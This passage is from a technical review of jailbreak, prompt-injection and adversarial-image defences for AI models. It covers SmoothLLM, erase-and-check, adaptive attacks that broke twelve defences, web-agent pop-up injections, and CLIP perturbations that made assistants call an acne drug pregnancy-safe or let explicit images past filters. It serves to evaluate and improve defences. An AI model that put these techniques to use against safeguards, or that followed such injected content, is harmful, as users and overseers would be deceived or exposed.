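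The low threshold makes RA-LLM much stricter than a majority vote. If the model refuses each copy of a harmful prompt with a probability of 0.4, RA-LLM rejects the prompt 95% of the time, while SmoothLLM with ten copies stops it only 37% of the time. Cao and colleagues could not set the threshold at zero, because deletions also garble harmless questions. "Do you like apples?" may become "Do you apples?", which the model may decline to answer. In their tests, RA-LLM cut GCG's success rate against Vicuna from 98.7% to 10.7%, and Vicuna still answered 98.7% of harmless requests, down from 99.3%. Another model, Guanaco, answered 92.0% of them, down from 95.3%.

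Cao and colleagues also prove a guarantee, but at these settings it can cover only attacks of one token. It requires the model to refuse more than t + c of the edited copies when the attack is replaced with meaningless filler. Here t is the 20% threshold and c is the chance that at least one token of the attack would survive the deletions. For a one-token attack, c is 0.7, so the model must refuse more than 90% of copies. For a two-token attack, c is at least 0.91, so the requirement exceeds 100% and cannot be met.

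*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes several altered versions of a prompt, usually eight, and flags the prompt if the model's answers to them differ by more than a threshold. Because it looks for disagreement between answers rather than for refusals, it can detect prompt injections as well as jailbreaks. For example, text hidden in a job application might get a screening program to recommend the applicant, and that output would contain nothing harmful for a judge to detect.

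On a collection of 15 kinds of attack, JailGuard classified 86.14% of text inputs and 82.90% of image inputs correctly. Its accuracy on harmless inputs was above 80%, so it could still flag almost one in five by mistake. Zhang and colleagues chose its settings using the same 15 kinds of attack. They warn that it may not do as well on new attacks, and recommend adjusting it for each model.

Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, deletes tokens in a fixed order rather than at random. It removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. A safety filter checks the original and every shortened version, and the system rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. Erase-and-check must therefore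 detect such attacks at least as often as the filter detects the original requests. According to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), Kumar and colleagues reported certified accuracies of 92% and 99% with two different filters.

This guarantee holds for any added string within the limit, even one designed to beat the defence. But the filter needs many more checks if the attack may be anywhere in the prompt, not only at the end. With a limit of 20 tokens, covering an attack at the end takes 21 checks, while covering a continuous block anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes about 1,800. Covering five tokens scattered anywhere in that prompt takes about 79 million. Each extra check is also another chance for the filter to flag a harmless prompt by mistake.

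### The assumption behind SmoothLLM's certificate

The voting formula needs a value for α. Robey and colleagues get one by assuming that the attack string is "k-unstable", which means that the attack fails if at least k characters of the string change and succeeds otherwise. α is then the chance that the random edits change at least k characters of the string. If the prompt has m characters, the attack string has s of them and SmoothLLM edits M, this chance is

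Σ C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), summed over i from k upwards,

ignoring the small chance that a new character is the same as the old one. The *SmoothLLM* paper prints C(M, i) where C(s, i) should be. This must be a misprint, since in the example below it would make α less than 0.01%.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, November 2025) tested the assumption on Vicuna and Llama 2. As the number of changed characters increased, the attack's success rate fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. The paper therefore proposed a weaker assumption, called (k, ε)-unstable, under which the attack may still succeed with a probability of up to ε after k or more changes. This multiplies the lower limit on α by 1 − ε.

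In their example, an organisation wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and sets ε at 0.05. The prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 belong to the attack string, and SmoothLLM edits 24. They fit the attack's success rate after k changes with the curve

0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which falls to 0.05 at k = 5.49, so they set k = 6. On average, 10 of the 24 edits land in the attack string, and the chance that at least six do is 97.8%. The lower limit on α is 0.95 × 0.978, or about 0.929. Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that ten copies are typically sufficient for the 95% target. By their own formula, ten copies would stop more than 99.99% of attacks, and two would stop 99.5%.

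The paper's figure references leave some doubt about which curve belongs in this calculation. The text gives the curve above for swap edits but cites a figure that shows a flow chart. It gives a slower curve, 0.165 × e^(−0.1121k) + 0.0427, for patch edits but cites a figure with a caption about swaps. The text is probably right, because the appendix uses the faster curve in its proof for swap edits and explains why swaps break attacks sooner. If the slower curve described swaps, k would have to be 28, and there would be no certificate because SmoothLLM edits only 24 characters in this example.

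A more serious problem is that the curves average over many attack strings, while the voting formula applies to one string at a time. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every string still works after 5% of random edits, and then the vote stops nearly all of them. It could also mean that one string in 20 still works after every edit, and then the vote never stops that string, however many copies it uses. An attacker would look for strings that survive every edit. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's threat model excludes attackers who adapt in this way, so their certificate only predicts results against known attacks, unlike the guarantees for images, which cover every change within a budget.

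### What the edits cost

Swapping 10% of characters leaves a five-letter word intact only 59% of the time. People and large models can often still read the result, but details get lost. When Robey and colleagues edited 5% of the characters in each of 20 copies of a prompt, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

The loss is larger for requests with exact requirements, such as writing a letter entirely in lower case. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that SmoothLLM reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy on such instructions from 63.2% to 44.0%. Robey and colleagues suggest avoiding the loss by returning the answer to the original prompt if the vote finds no jailbreak. As described, this would return the jailbroken answer whenever the edits had stopped the attack, so they probably left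 out a step. RA-LLM instead refuses the prompt when the edits stop the attack.

More copies also require more computation. In Lin and colleagues' tests of their own method, a response took 0.7 seconds with a single run, 1.6 seconds with two copies and 7.7 seconds with ten. RA-LLM added less than 20% to the response time because it generates only the start of each extra answer. However, Cao and colleagues timed it on attacks, where it can stop once there are enough refusals. A harmless prompt usually needs all 20 checks.

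Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one attack string, far more than SmoothLLM needs to resist it. But an attacker can reuse a successful string, while the defender has to run the extra copies for every prompt, including harmless ones.

### Rewriting instead of scrambling

Some defences try to keep the prompt readable. SemanticSmooth, a 2024 method, makes each copy by paraphrasing, summarising, translating or otherwise rewriting the prompt, and then takes a vote. Lin and colleagues' method scrambles some characters or words and then rewrites the result, which is meant to break the attack and restore normal text.

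The table shows their results for Vicuna. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo are attacks that use a language model to write persuasive prompts in ordinary language. The first three columns of numbers are attack success rates, and the last is accuracy on harmless instructions.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
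| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 35.4% |
| Scrambling, then rewriting | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Rewriting the prompt preserved most of the model's accuracy and stopped more attacks than character edits did. Erase-and-check worked best against the PAIR attack but halved the model's accuracy on harmless instructions.

The "guarantee" in Lin and colleagues' title is conditional. Their theorem gives the α needed for a vote to reach a chosen success rate, but it does not show that α stays that high under any attack. The theorem is also stricter than necessary. For a 95% success rate with ten copies, it requires an α of about 0.89, while the exact voting formula gives 0.70.

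### Do these defences withstand stronger attacks?

When α is high, the result of the vote depends little on chance. At α = 0.929, a vote over ten copies lets an attack through only about once in 50,000 attempts. Chance matters much more when α is near one half, and a better attack can lower α to that level.

The designers' own tests against attackers who knew about the defence were weak. Robey and colleagues optimised strings against a simplified, differentiable version of SmoothLLM, but these did no better against the real one than ordinary GCG strings. Cao and colleagues ran two automated attacks directly against RA-LLM, and neither ever succeeded. But ordinary GCG strings had beaten RA-LLM about 11% of the time, and an informed attacker could have used those. When Cao and colleagues combined GCG with random deletions during the search, the loss did not converge, so the search failed.

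Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, built a stronger version of GCG that optimises against the complete defended system. On 50 AdvBench requests, models with SmoothLLM refused 62% to 68% of the attacked prompts. If every other response counts as a success, the attack succeeded on 32% to 38%, compared with less than 1% for GCG in the original tests. A sample of 50 could be off by about 13 points, which is too little to explain the difference. SmoothLLM is therefore unstable, mainly because its protection depends on how well the attacker searches.

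Chen and colleagues think even these figures overstate SmoothLLM's robustness. The same attack reduced the robustness of most defences without randomness to 0%, and they suspect that random edits make harmful strings harder for the attack to find but don't eliminate them. To get a lower limit on robustness, they calculated certificates for safety detectors that classify many randomly edited copies of a prompt.

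A version that hides tokens at random shows why such certificates are small. If it hides each token with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens, the chance that at least one changed token stays visible is 1 − βᵈ. The attack can lower the share of copies the detector flags by at most that amount. Suppose the detector flags 99% of copies when nine-tenths of the tokens are hidden. It is then guaranteed to flag more than half of them after the attacker changes six tokens, but not after seven. Few detectors can recognise a harmful request from a tenth of its tokens. Chen and colleagues replaced tokens at random instead of hiding them, and certified a detector based on GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in the prompt. They certified a Llama 3 detector against an average of 6.41 changed tokens when the changes were confined to an added suffix, but the strings in their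 own attacks had 20 tokens.

### Attacks carried by meaning

Many jailbreaks contain no fragile string. An attacker may present a harmful request as a scene in a story or ask the model to play an expert who answers everything. Such a prompt still makes sense with a few spelling mistakes, so the model can respond as before. Deleting the end does not help if the beginning already sets up the story or role, and an accurate paraphrase preserves it. Consistent with this, Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly than GCG's as they changed more characters, and levelled off at a higher value.

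The early tests found some protection against attacks of this kind. SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate against Vicuna and GPT-4. RA-LLM reduced the success rate of hand-written jailbreaks on Vicuna from more than 98% to 12%, although Cao and colleagues used only five such jailbreaks, each with 30 harmful questions.

Pratap and colleagues ran a broader test in August 2026. They tried 100 jailbreaks that rely on meaning, collected from more than 40 public sources, on six open models. The jailbreaks' average success rate was 13.33% without a defence, 15.17% with SmoothLLM, 13.16% with erase-and-check and 16.00% with SemanticSmooth. Erase-and-check gave the same result whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt.

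Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so only the other two could show a benefit. SmoothLLM lowered the attack success rate on one, Granite 4.1, from 56% to 49%, which could be chance. The rate rose on the other, Phi-4, from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the edits make harmful requests look unlike those in a model's safety training, so the model refuses them less often.

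That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it should never help an attack. Yet when Pratap and colleagues added it to DeepSeek-R1, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11%. Random variation between runs or some detail of the set-up must have caused that rise, and could also explain much of the 14-point rise on Phi-4. The lack of any large benefit is more convincing, since SmoothLLM had cut GCG's success rate by more than 50 points on one model and almost 100 on the other.

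These results support the view that character edits are a narrow defence, at least against jailbreaks in general. They do not refute the certificates of SmoothLLM or erase-and-check, which cover only strings added to a request. Rewriting the prompt extends protection to some persuasive prompts, as Lin and colleagues' results for PAIR show, but AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded on 38% of requests against the best rewriting method on Vicuna. Erase-and-check's success against PAIR probably comes more from its safety filter than from the deletions, because a PAIR prompt has no added string to delete.

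## Do safety training and filters for language models withstand attackers who adapt?

Random edits work mainly against attack strings that break easily. Safety training and filters are meant to respond to what a text asks for, however an attacker words it, so in principle they could also stop persuasive jailbreaks and prompt injections. Many designers reported that almost no attacks got through, but most had tested their defence against a fixed list of known attacks, or against an automated attack that was not adapted to it.

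In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations re-tested twelve of these defences with adaptive attacks, as earlier researchers had done for image defences. They broke all twelve, in most cases with an attack success rate above 90%. Their paper, *The Attacker Moves Second*, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

### The twelve defences

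Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage optimised to prevent harmful answers. Another three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Four use filters, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe: Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.

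The last two defences rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats failure as a sign of an injection. MELON runs an AI agent a second time but replaces the user's request with a different one. If the agent takes the same action again, the instruction for it probably came from the untrusted text.

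Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows how the defence works and can query the defended system. Attacks on the filters also used each filter's confidence score, and one attack on RPO used the model's gradients. They allowed the attacker a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not secure in the way that encryption is. They checked every successful attack by hand.

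The attacks succeeded on 98% of harmful requests against RPO, on 100% against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tried against StruQ. A model protected by Data Sentinel did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy when under attack, about as well as an undefended model.

They tested most of the other defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent reads emails, files and messages that may contain injections. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded in 2% of cases, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 96%. The table shows results for seven defences added to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, using 80 scenarios and up to 800 queries for each. The last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed when it was not under attack.

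| Defence | Gemini, static attack | Gemini, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack | Gemini, ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
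| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Static attacks succeeded against Spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. But the 1% appears to come from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which alone held static attacks to 5%. With Gemini, Spotlighting barely helped even in the static test. Adaptive attacks succeeded least often against PIGuard, at 71%, but PIGuard cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by almost half.

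GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack, with success rates of 47% to 81%. Static attacks on it never succeeded, even without a defence, so a static test can mislead people about a model's own safety training as well as about added defences. Knowing about the defence also helped the attacker, whose success rate against MELON on a Llama model rose from 76% to 95%.

### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person always succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because many participants tried each scenario but the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than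 the search.

Most individual submissions failed. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the defence and 0.4% with it. But in the PromptGuard challenge, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was higher with the defence (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). Each defence had only one task, and participants varied in skill and effort, so these rates are not a sound basis for ranking the defences. They do show that a defence can stop most attempts and still fail against the best attackers.

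### How far the results reach

The success rates for the twelve defences are not all comparable, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and generally used the benchmark that the defence's designers had used. They left out designs in which an agent plans its actions before reading untrusted text, since their attack would be bound to fail in most of the scenarios. They accept that filters help stop unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, although combining several filters did not stop theirs.

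In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, a separate group (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested seven of the same defences on a small Qwen model and found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. The most successful static attack on each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. Part of this gap may come from the choice of test cases, because the static tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests used a subset of 40 on which the model was known to be vulnerable. The adaptive rates were far below those in *The Attacker Moves Second*, so the measured strength of a defence depends heavily on the attacker and the model.

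Newer models also look safer in short tests than in longer ones. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, used language models to attack three leading models in 21 scenarios. On the first attempt, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded, but 8.3% to 19.0% succeeded when the attacker had 15 rounds and could learn from earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall rates (8.3% and 11.1%), but in one scenario their rates were 60% and 7%. An average over scenarios can therefore hide a serious weakness in one of them.

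### Saved attacks and attacks found during training

In MetaSecAlign's training examples, an unrelated instruction is inserted into the text the model has to process, using a fixed template. The model learns to prefer the answer to the user's request over the answer to the inserted instruction. But it can do well in training by learning what these insertions look like, and an attacker can then word the instruction differently.

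Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers trained on a fixed set of perturbations, which fail against new ones. In their view, image models became meaningfully robust only through training that keeps searching for new perturbations, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search.

This search takes a lot of computation for text, but *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) made it practical for prompt injections. For each training example, a language model generates 240 injections against the current version of the model being trained, and training uses the most effective one. Training a Llama model with eight billion parameters took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

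They also changed MetaSecAlign's loss. Let x be an input with an injection, y₁ the answer to the user's request and y₂ the answer to the injected instruction. Both methods minimise

−log σ( β · [ log( p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x) ) − log( q(y₁|x₀) / q(y₂|x₀) ) ] ),

where p gives the probabilities of the model in training, q gives those of the original model, σ is the logistic function and β is 0.1. In MetaSecAlign, x₀ is the same as x. In SecPO, x₀ is the input without the injection.

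Suppose the original model favours the right answer by 99 to 1 without an attack, but the wrong answer by 9 to 1 under attack. After some training, the model favours the right answer by 9 to 1 under attack. MetaSecAlign's loss compares these new odds with the original model's odds under attack. They are 81 times better, so its gradient shrinks. SecPO's loss compares the new odds with the original model's odds without an attack, which are still 11 times better than the new ones, so its gradient for this example is about 1.4 times as large as MetaSecAlign's.

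Chen and colleagues tested the Llama model with three adaptive attacks that they had not used in training. The attacks succeeded in 7% to 12% of cases, compared with 85% to 95% against MetaSecAlign's method. They then trained a larger Qwen model on the attacks saved from the Llama run, without running a new search. On AgentDojo, with 800 attempts per scenario, the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% against MetaSecAlign's method and 81.3% against the undefended model. The Qwen model's average score on six ordinary tests did not fall.

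The Qwen result qualifies the argument against fixed sets, because a saved set can work, even for a different model, if it comes from a strong enough search. The designers ran these tests themselves, although one of them had built the search attack for *The Attacker Moves Second*. The AgentDojo figure is based on only 80 scenarios.

Training a model on attacks found by automated search can also make it more vulnerable to other attacks. When He and colleagues added attacks from an automated attacker to the training data, the attacker kept reusing two successful templates. The trained model resisted those, but the success rate of a different family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Their defence, RETA, rewards the attacker for finding new strategies and trains the model to check that each action follows from the user's request. In their tests, none of six adaptive attacks succeeded against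 RETA in more than 10% of cases.

### WARD

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, trained a filter to detect injections while an agent uses websites. The filter reads the user's request, the page's code and a screenshot. After training it on about 177,000 examples, they had an attacker model repeatedly rewrite injections to get past it, using a record of what had worked. They then trained the filter on the injections that succeeded.

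In the WARD paper's own adaptive tests, attacks succeeded on about 3% to 6% of examples when the attacker had ten attempts, twice the number allowed in training. A different adaptive attack, on text tasks unlike those in training, succeeded against WARD in about 3% of cases and against PromptGuard in 92%. WARD also raised false alarms on only about 0.25% of the steps in ordinary web tasks.

A group at the University of Utah got very different results when it tested WARD in November 2026. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built mock web pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that a session had expired. Each pop-up's button led to a harmful download or a page the attacker controlled, but the screenshot did not show the destination. The attacker could revise each page up to ten times. Agents protected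 by WARD completed the harmful action in 92% to 96% of runs.

WARD's failure here is mainly evidence that the filter is narrow. Even the unrevised pages succeeded in 87% to 92% of runs, about as often as with no defence. SnapGuard, another filter in the same study, was unstable. For agents that read both screenshots and page elements, the attack success rate rose from 15.9% on unrevised pages to 80.6% on revised ones.

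Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD on their attack pages. This cut the attack success rate to 0%, but the retrained filter flagged 39% to 77% of harmless versions of the same pop-ups, up from about 1%. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. The 0% is also weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker could not revise the pages to adapt to the retrained filter.

### JBShield and its replacement

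JBShield looks for jailbreaks in a language model's internal activations instead of in the text. It computes one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its designers reported that adaptive attacks on Llama 3 never succeeded.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, found that a prompt can pass this rule if just one of the scores is low. Their main attack had a success rate of up to 53.4%, but that figure excludes the 12 of 100 prompts for which the attack found no candidate. Across all prompts, the rate was about 47%. When they recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, success rates still ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

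They then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. It measures how closely the model's activations align with a direction associated with refusing requests, at three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt. This gives a list of 15 numbers, f. RTV compares f with the average μ for a group of ordinary prompts, using the Mahalanobis distance

d = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) ),

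where Σ describes how the numbers vary together within the group. With only one number, d would be the number of standard deviations from the average. RTV computes d for a group of harmless prompts and a group of plainly harmful ones, and flags a prompt that is far from both. It can ignore prompts that resemble the plainly harmful group, because the model should already refuse them.

RTV caught all 164 of the prompts that Derya and Sunar had made to attack JBShield. It was less reliable against persuasive prompts, catching only 58% of those from the PAIR attack. Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of prompts and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

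There are good reasons to doubt the 7%. The designers attacked their own defence, on one model, and stopped after 600 steps per prompt. The attack's printed formula also seems to contain a mistake. One term is meant to bring prompts closer to the harmless group, but minimising it would move them further away. This may be a misprint, but the attack worked best with the smallest weight they tried on that term, as one would expect if the term was hindering it. An outside test with a corrected attack would settle the question.

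### Are these problems harder than the ones for images?

In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that jailbreaks are harder to defend against and to evaluate than image attacks, because they lack an agreed limit on how much the attacker may change the input and a clear test of success. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model, since an attacker who wants only harmful information doesn't need the model to stay useful for anything else.

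Effective defences are harder to find because harm has no formula that an attack could maximise or a proof could bound, so designers lack a reliable automatic search for attacks to use in training and testing. Defences are harder to evaluate too. If a defence and its test use the same language model to judge answers, the defence can get a perfect score by blocking every answer the model judges harmful, even when the model is wrong. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

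The argument is strongest for jailbreaks. Success is easier to define for many prompt injections, because a program can check, for example, whether an agent sent the attacker's email. Better checks can also make the results more accurate. Chen and colleagues found that one benchmark's official rule, which looks for a particular word in the answer, wrongly counted 67 of 1,024 answers as successful attacks, sometimes because the word appeared inside a longer one. When they required nine verdicts from language models to agree, the results always matched their own labels.

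Rando and colleagues recommend that papers make clear whether they study a real security risk or try to advance scientific understanding. For the second purpose, they favour narrow, formal problems, and they see little hope of solving vaguer ones if researchers cannot solve these. They acknowledge the view that a system of imperfect defences may be secure enough in practice. The low success rates per submission in the human contest give this view some support where a company can notice repeated attempts and block the attacker. Those rates are less reassuring where an attacker can practise on a copy of the system. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, pages optimised against one agent also worked on two others in 84% to 95% of runs, without any further queries.

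## Are deployed image-reading assistants protected against altered images?

Most of the image defences above protect classifiers that sort pictures into fixed classes, and few attackers gain anything from making a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues argued that researchers who study a set of attack rules for security reasons should name at least one realistic attacker who would follow them. One of their examples shows how hard that can be. A command hidden in a television advertisement might make a home voice assistant unlock a door. Hiding the command matters only if somebody is listening and the device does not confirm it aloud. An attacker willing to risk a spoken reply would probably also risk a strange-sounding advertisement, and so would have no need to hide the command.

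Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, reply that such attackers now exist, because people ask AI assistants to interpret images for them. Users of the social network X ask its assistant, Grok, whether a photograph is real, and shoppers ask assistants to compare products. A small change is useful because the user sees the same picture and would notice a large one. In one test, they altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would take it for a prenatal supplement. Five of six leading models called the medicine safe during pregnancy every time, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised it.

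The reply is convincing for misinformation and product fraud, where the attacker has to deceive a person as well as the model. It is weaker for another use the paper describes, getting forbidden images past a content filter, because the people who want those images would tolerate visible changes, as would the viewers of the pirated boxing match in Gilmer and colleagues' example.

### The test of production systems

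The attack uses CLIP, a family of public models trained on pictures and their captions. A CLIP encoder turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and a matching caption gets a similar list. Zhang and colleagues used PGD to alter a photograph until its embeddings in several CLIP models resembled those of a different image or phrase. They then showed it to production systems whose weights they could not see: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. The usual ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, though the medicine packet needed 32/255. Zhang and colleagues chose a technique from 2016 to find out how little skill an attacker needs.

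For the identity test, they altered photographs of ten public figures so that each resembled each of the other nine, which gave 90 images.

| Model | Failed to name the right person | Named the person the attacker chose |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 22.2% |

In the content-filter test, three image generators refused every request to turn ten explicit images into cartoons. After the researchers altered the images to resemble dolls or teddy bears, the generators accepted 70% to 100% of the requests, and the cartoons kept the explicit content. Two commercial nudity detectors also passed the altered images. In a similar test, a Gemini image model refused every request to edit photographs of public figures but accepted 86% once the photographs had been altered.

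The paper's headline range of 22% to 100% comes from the identity and explicit-image tests, which did not include Claude Opus 4.6 and included GPT-5.4 only through its image generator. The researchers left both models out of the identity test because they decline to identify people, but they do not always do so. When shown an altered screenshot of a news report on the death of the actor Ahn Sung-ki, both models named Elon Musk in every attempt, although the text gave the actor's name.

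One test covered all six developers' models, using eight photographs of historical events altered to match the phrase "fake news". The share of answers calling the event fake ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for a Gemini image model. This is the least convincing of the tests, because the photographs really had been altered. ChatGPT's answer that the moon landing image "appears altered / synthetic" was literally true. Altering the same photographs by the same amount towards an unrelated target would have shown how much of the effect came from the phrase.

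The attack has other limits. With a budget of 4/255, almost no attempts in the identity test produced the chosen name. Prominent text in an image makes the attack harder. A long answer can also expose it, as when Grok mentioned Roaccutane while explaining why a common painkiller was unsafe. An attentive user can see some of the perturbations. But an attacker can try many altered images privately and publish only one that works, so the average success rates understate the risk.

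### Why the changes carry over, and why refusal training doesn't help

An assistant that reads images usually has an encoder that turns the picture into numbers and a language model that answers from those numbers. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), developers often use encoders pretrained on large datasets, and the assistant inherits their weaknesses. Encoders trained separately can also represent pictures in similar ways, so a change that misleads one may mislead another, much as perturbations made for one purifier often defeated others.

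Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that the perturbations carry real visual content. When they optimised random noise to match the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking", the result contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. Such a perturbation depends less on the quirks of one network. By contrast, images optimised to make a model break its rules have transferred unreliably to other models in earlier studies.

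Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but these attacks make the request appear harmless. If the encoder's output for an explicit photograph resembles its output for a doll, the model is unlikely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the image generator still works from the visible content, which would explain why the cartoons showed the original subject. Web search is unlikely to solve the problem either, since altered photographs also misled reverse image search on Google, Bing and Yandex.

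### Newer attacks and newer models

Later studies in 2026 used stronger attacks, also made on public models. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported an average success rate of 77.1% on ten leading models, compared with 36.2% and 44.0% for two earlier attacks. On GPT-5.4, the new attack succeeded 77.2% of the time and one of the earlier attacks 29.1%, so a test with the older attack would have made the model look much safer than it was. In October, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reported that an attack optimised under varied brightness and colour balance consistently outperformed earlier ones on both open and closed models.

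A newer model is not necessarily harder to mislead. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7.

These rates depend on how closely the model's answer must match the attacker's target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes a strict test that counts an attack as successful only if a similarity score reaches 0.9. Under this test, its best attack succeeded on 3.3% to 15.0% of images, with average similarities between about 0.4 and 0.6. Most answers matched the target only partly. That may be enough to discredit a photograph or get it past a filter, but not to make an assistant name a particular product.

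Nie and colleagues found that raising a model's reasoning effort did not reliably protect it and sometimes made the attack succeed more often. In the strict test, switching on Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning mode raised the attack's success rate from 12.1% to 15.0%, while the rate for GPT-5.4 fell slightly, from 3.8% to 3.3%.

### Making the image encoder robust

Since the attack works through the encoder, one remedy is to apply adversarial training there. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tuned a CLIP encoder to minimise

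max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖², over all images z within ε of x.

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the new one, and x is an unaltered image. PGD searches for the altered image z whose embedding under φ is furthest from φ₀'s embedding of x, and training pulls the two embeddings together. If the loss reached zero, the new encoder would give every altered image the embedding that the original encoder gives the clean one. An assistant built on the original encoder could then use the new one without retraining. The method needs no labels, and the fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

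Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoders inside LLaVA-1.5, an open assistant. The table shows the assistant's average score on two captioning and two question-answering tests. Captioning scores can exceed 100, so the averages are not percentages.

| Encoder | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| Robust CLIP, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
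| Robust CLIP, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The attackers had full access to the defended assistant, and the encoder has ordinary gradients, so this is a fairly strong test. The researchers also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell shares, using 10,000 attack steps per image. The attack always worked with the original encoder but failed in all 150 attempts with the encoder trained at 4/255, though the true success rate could still be about 2%. The paper says such attacks are "no longer possible", but the table shows that an attacker who only wants a wrong or useless answer can still often get one.

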